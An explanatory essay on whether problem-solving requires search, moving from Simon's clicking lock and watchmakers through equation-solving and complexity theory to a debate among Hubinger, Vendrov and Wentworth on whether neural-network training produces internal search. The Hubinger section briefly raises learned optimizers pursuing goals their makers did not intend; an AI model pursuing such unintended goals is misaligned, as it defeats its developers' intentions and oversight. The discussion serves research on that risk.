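Even blind trial and error works well on this lock. A device could start with four wrong digits, repeatedly set a random dial to a random digit, and undo any change that doesn't produce a new click. It would need about 83 tries on average. The thief's orderly method is nearly four times as fast, but the clicks matter far more, making the thief over 200 times as fast as without them.

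Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the same point with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar would need fifty billion billion tries on average to open it, but only 500 if each dial clicked when turned to its correct setting. The clicks correspond to any sign that part of a solution is right, such as a proof checker accepting a single step.

Often a part works only in combination with others. The table shows the most tries a thief could need if the lock clicks only when more than one dial is correct.

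| Correct dials needed for a click | Four dials, ten settings each | Ten dials, a hundred settings each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 1,000 |
| A pair | 200 | 50,000 |
| All of them | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |

Gradual improvement can therefore replace a huge search if the parts are nearly independent, or form small groups that a person can test separately. Someone who changes one dial at a time will miss a pair of dials that clicks only when both are set correctly, which was the weakness of Smeaton's method.

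Partial successes also have to last. Simon tells of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) Evolution and craft traditions can also build complicated things in stages, provided that the halfway stages are useful enough for organisms or workshops to keep reproducing them.

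### Solving equations without guessing

Some methods of solving problems involve no trial and error, although Simon concluded that human problem-solving is "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". Suppose two coffees and a tea cost 11 euros, and one coffee and a tea cost 7. Subtracting the smaller bill from the larger gives the price of one coffee, 4 euros, so the tea costs 3.

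Gauss-Jordan elimination does the same for any number of bills and prices. Ten unknown prices, each a whole number from 0 to 99, have 10²⁰ possible combinations, as many as there are settings on Simon's safe. If the ten bills allow only one solution, elimination finds it in roughly a thousand steps of arithmetic. It doesn't need clicks, because the bills already contain enough information to work out the prices.

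This method doesn't store answers and handles new bills as easily as old ones, so a system can solve problems it has never met without trying candidate answers. But it solves only one kind of problem, and someone has to recognise that kind first. In a comment on John Wentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Oliver Sourbut described a related method as a powerful heuristic rather than search proper. A person using it must notice that the problem has the right form, remember the method and judge that it will work. An expert may get this right at once, while someone less sure may have to consider several methods.

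A machine might therefore match people by combining many such methods with a good rule for choosing among them. This is logically possible, but it would work only if enough human problems had a structure that some direct method could use.

### Problems with no known shortcut

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose someone has 60 weights and wants to know whether some of them add up to a certain total. Checking one selection takes a single sum, but there are 2⁶⁰ selections, about a billion billion. A faster method divides the weights into two halves, lists the billion or so sums that each half can make, and looks for one sum from each list that together make the total. Adding two weights still doubles the length of both lists.

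Many scheduling and routing problems are linked to this one, so that a fast method for every case of any one of them would give fast methods for all the others. A method counts as fast if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any of these problems. Many also believe that preparing in advance wouldn't help in general, because no compact rule could answer every case, even if it only had to handle problems of one size.

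These beliefs are about the hardest cases as problems grow, so a heuristic may still solve most everyday cases or get close to the target. They apply equally to methods that try candidates and methods that don't, so they don't imply that a successful solver must be searching. They also don't rule out human-level ability without search, since people can't solve the hardest cases quickly either.

Mathematicians have proved a different limit, on rules that give a yes-or-no answer based on a set of yes-or-no facts. For ten facts, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. McDermott notes that a circuit for a rule chosen at random needs a number of components that grows exponentially with the number of facts. Like the lock without clicks, most possible rules therefore have no regularity that a much shorter method could use. Fast rules of thumb work because the problems people face are far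 from random.

### Would training produce a searcher?

Engineers who train a neural network don't choose how it solves problems. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued that training may produce networks that search, and worried that these networks could pursue goals their makers did not intend. They meant search in the narrow sense, guided by an objective the system itself contains.

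Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compactness assumes that training favours simple methods. Listing every turn through a maze with 200 two-way junctions takes 200 bits, so lists for a thousand such mazes take 200,000 bits. A program that can find a path through any maze might need only a few thousand bits. They suggest that training might produce such a program even from a single maze, if the maze were complicated enough and training favoured short programs strongly enough.

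But a short program can solve a maze without comparing routes. If all the walls are connected, a person who keeps one hand on the wall will get from the entrance to the exit, after walking into some dead ends. That rule is very short, and elimination is compact too. Compactness therefore favours general problem-solving over stored answers, but it favours candidate search only if no direct method is as short.

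Hubinger and colleagues also argued that varied surroundings favour search. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of selection, spread over *N* different situations. A network that can supply *x* bits itself by searching uses up *f(x)* of the training. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and training a search that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 400 of them. With ten situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 80 with it. With a hundred, each gets 10 without search and 26 with it, so search is better.

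This is an argument for search in the narrow sense, but it assumes every situation needs completely different behaviour. If one good rule covers many situations, search has less of an advantage. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought an ordinary network would plausibly need something like an internal tree search to play chess well. Later networks played well in a single pass, and researchers found some look-ahead inside one of them, so the prediction was at least partly right.

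### Vendrov's reply

Hubinger and colleagues conceded that a penalty on running time would favour ready-made heuristics. Vendrov's reply, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, focused on running time. The shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. His example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. With ten different items, that takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

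Training a network answers a different question. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps, 100 million multiplications per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory, and asks which settings give the best approximate answer. Any calculation the network uses to compare options can't be used to improve its first choice. If judging one option took a fifth of the total calculation available, the network could judge at most five.

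This is a good argument against extensive candidate search in a single pass, but not against general problem-solving. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as random mazes. The argument also applies less to language models that write a chain of thought, since they aren't limited to one pass. Hubinger and colleagues had expected the ability to save and reuse intermediate results to favour search, and chain-of-thought models did write out several candidate moves in four-in-a-row.

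Vendrov also denied that training favours compactness. Wentworth argued that a method that needs few parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more of the network's possible settings produce it and training is more likely to find it. Vendrov replied that training favours parameters with small values, which isn't the same as favouring short descriptions. He added that engineers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal if true. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, but they were trained on different data, so they don't show how far GPT-3 itself could have been compressed.

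### Wentworth's answer

Some people doubted that networks would learn to search. Wentworth thought they were picturing a system that lists complete plans and discards the bad ones. A better system could make its own heuristics by solving an easier version of the problem. In a maze, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide.

The same method works on roads. Suppose a driver knows a route to the coast that is 95 kilometres long. After 30 kilometres, another route reaches a town that is 70 kilometres from the same destination in a straight line. This second route must be at least 100 kilometres long, so the driver can reject it without exploring the rest. The method also works for other destinations, so not every new goal requires a new set of heuristics. This supports heuristic search in particular, because the estimates help the driver decide which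 routes to examine.

Wentworth's argument from recursion is that large problems often contain smaller ones of the same kind. A procedure that accepts any goal can call itself on each part, so training needs to produce it only once. The Tower of Hanoi is an extreme example. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, but the method for three disks still works, because moving the upper 19 is the same puzzle with one disk fewer. This is a strong argument for general problem-solving, but it has little bearing on candidate search, since the method never tries a wrong move.

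Vendrov accepted that general ways of making heuristics were a strong reason to expect networks to learn something like A\*, but he rejected the argument from compactness. He thought recursion mattered only in networks that feed their results back into themselves, which the leading language models of 2022 did not do internally. A chain of thought now gives such models a similar ability through the text they write.

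Another commenter, Leon Lang, asked whether solving the smaller problems would still require trying candidates. Wentworth replied that trying candidates works badly when many things can vary at once, but well enough once the problem is in small pieces. A thief who can test the dials separately still tries digits, but needs at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. If he is right, people may try many candidates for small parts of a problem but hardly any complete plans.

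It may also be hard to say whether a trained network searches. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that a network with a fixed number of steps can only approximate a search that might need any number of them, and must do so with heuristics. These heuristics may themselves carry out parts of a search, such as evaluating or eliminating options. Such a network might have enough layers to check every branch of a small maze, but in a larger maze the same network, with the same parameters, would need heuristics to choose which branches to skip.
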